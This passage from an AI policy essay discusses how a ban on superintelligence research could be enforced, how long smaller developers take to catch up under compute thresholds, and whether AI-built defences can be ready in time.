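Enforcement is the harder problem. Large secret projects would probably be noticed, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without being detected. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. The draft lets existing models keep running on the assumption that they couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence. That was reasonable in August 2025, but METR's tentative guess that AI assistance explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes it doubtful. An agreement signed now might have to require monitoring of how people use AI models as well as how they train them, which is a much larger task because running a model takes so few chips.

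Barnett recommends steps governments could take before deciding on any ban. They could track existing chips, limit the spread of chip-making equipment, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. Barnett wants them to start early because algorithmic discoveries are almost impossible to reverse and nobody knows how to recognise the point at which control is lost.

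### Building defences during the delay

Others accept that capabilities will spread and want governments to prepare during the delay that Pilz, Heim and Brown expect between the largest developers reaching a capability and everyone else reaching it. Amodei argues that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defenses against careless or malicious ones. For example, a company whose model finds serious software flaws could give the model to the software's maintainers first, so they can fix the flaws before attackers have a similar model.

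Under this strategy, a compute threshold has to identify the leading developers so that they can be required to report what their models can do, but it doesn't have to cover everyone who catches up later. Rules based on a developer's size would work almost as well.

The time available depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the first developer uses 10²⁷ FLOP, and a smaller one can afford 10²⁵, which costs about $20 million. The smaller developer catches up after 4.2 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and after 16 months if they improve thirtyfold. Cheaper chips shorten the first delay to about three years and the second to about 14 months. Some of that time passes before anyone recognises the danger, and the delay ends at once if someone steals or publishes the first model's weights.

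A year may be enough to fix the most important software, but many defences take longer. According to Amodei's June essay, a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. A new treatment for an engineered disease would therefore arrive too late at either rate unless regulators moved faster. Amodei proposes reforms to speed up approval, partly for this reason.

Scher and colleagues object that some attacks may always take fewer resources than the defence against them, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders eventually win, AI systems may be able to carry out attacks before anyone has protected the targets. They think it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would produce at least one catastrophic technology that people couldn't defend against in time.

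Their objection is strongest for superintelligence, which could be dangerous in its first developer's hands, before governments can use any delay. It is weaker for the capabilities that current laws address, where governments can lengthen the delay by requiring leading developers to protect their weights from theft, as Amodei proposes, and by stopping the release of models whose dangers nobody can yet defend against.
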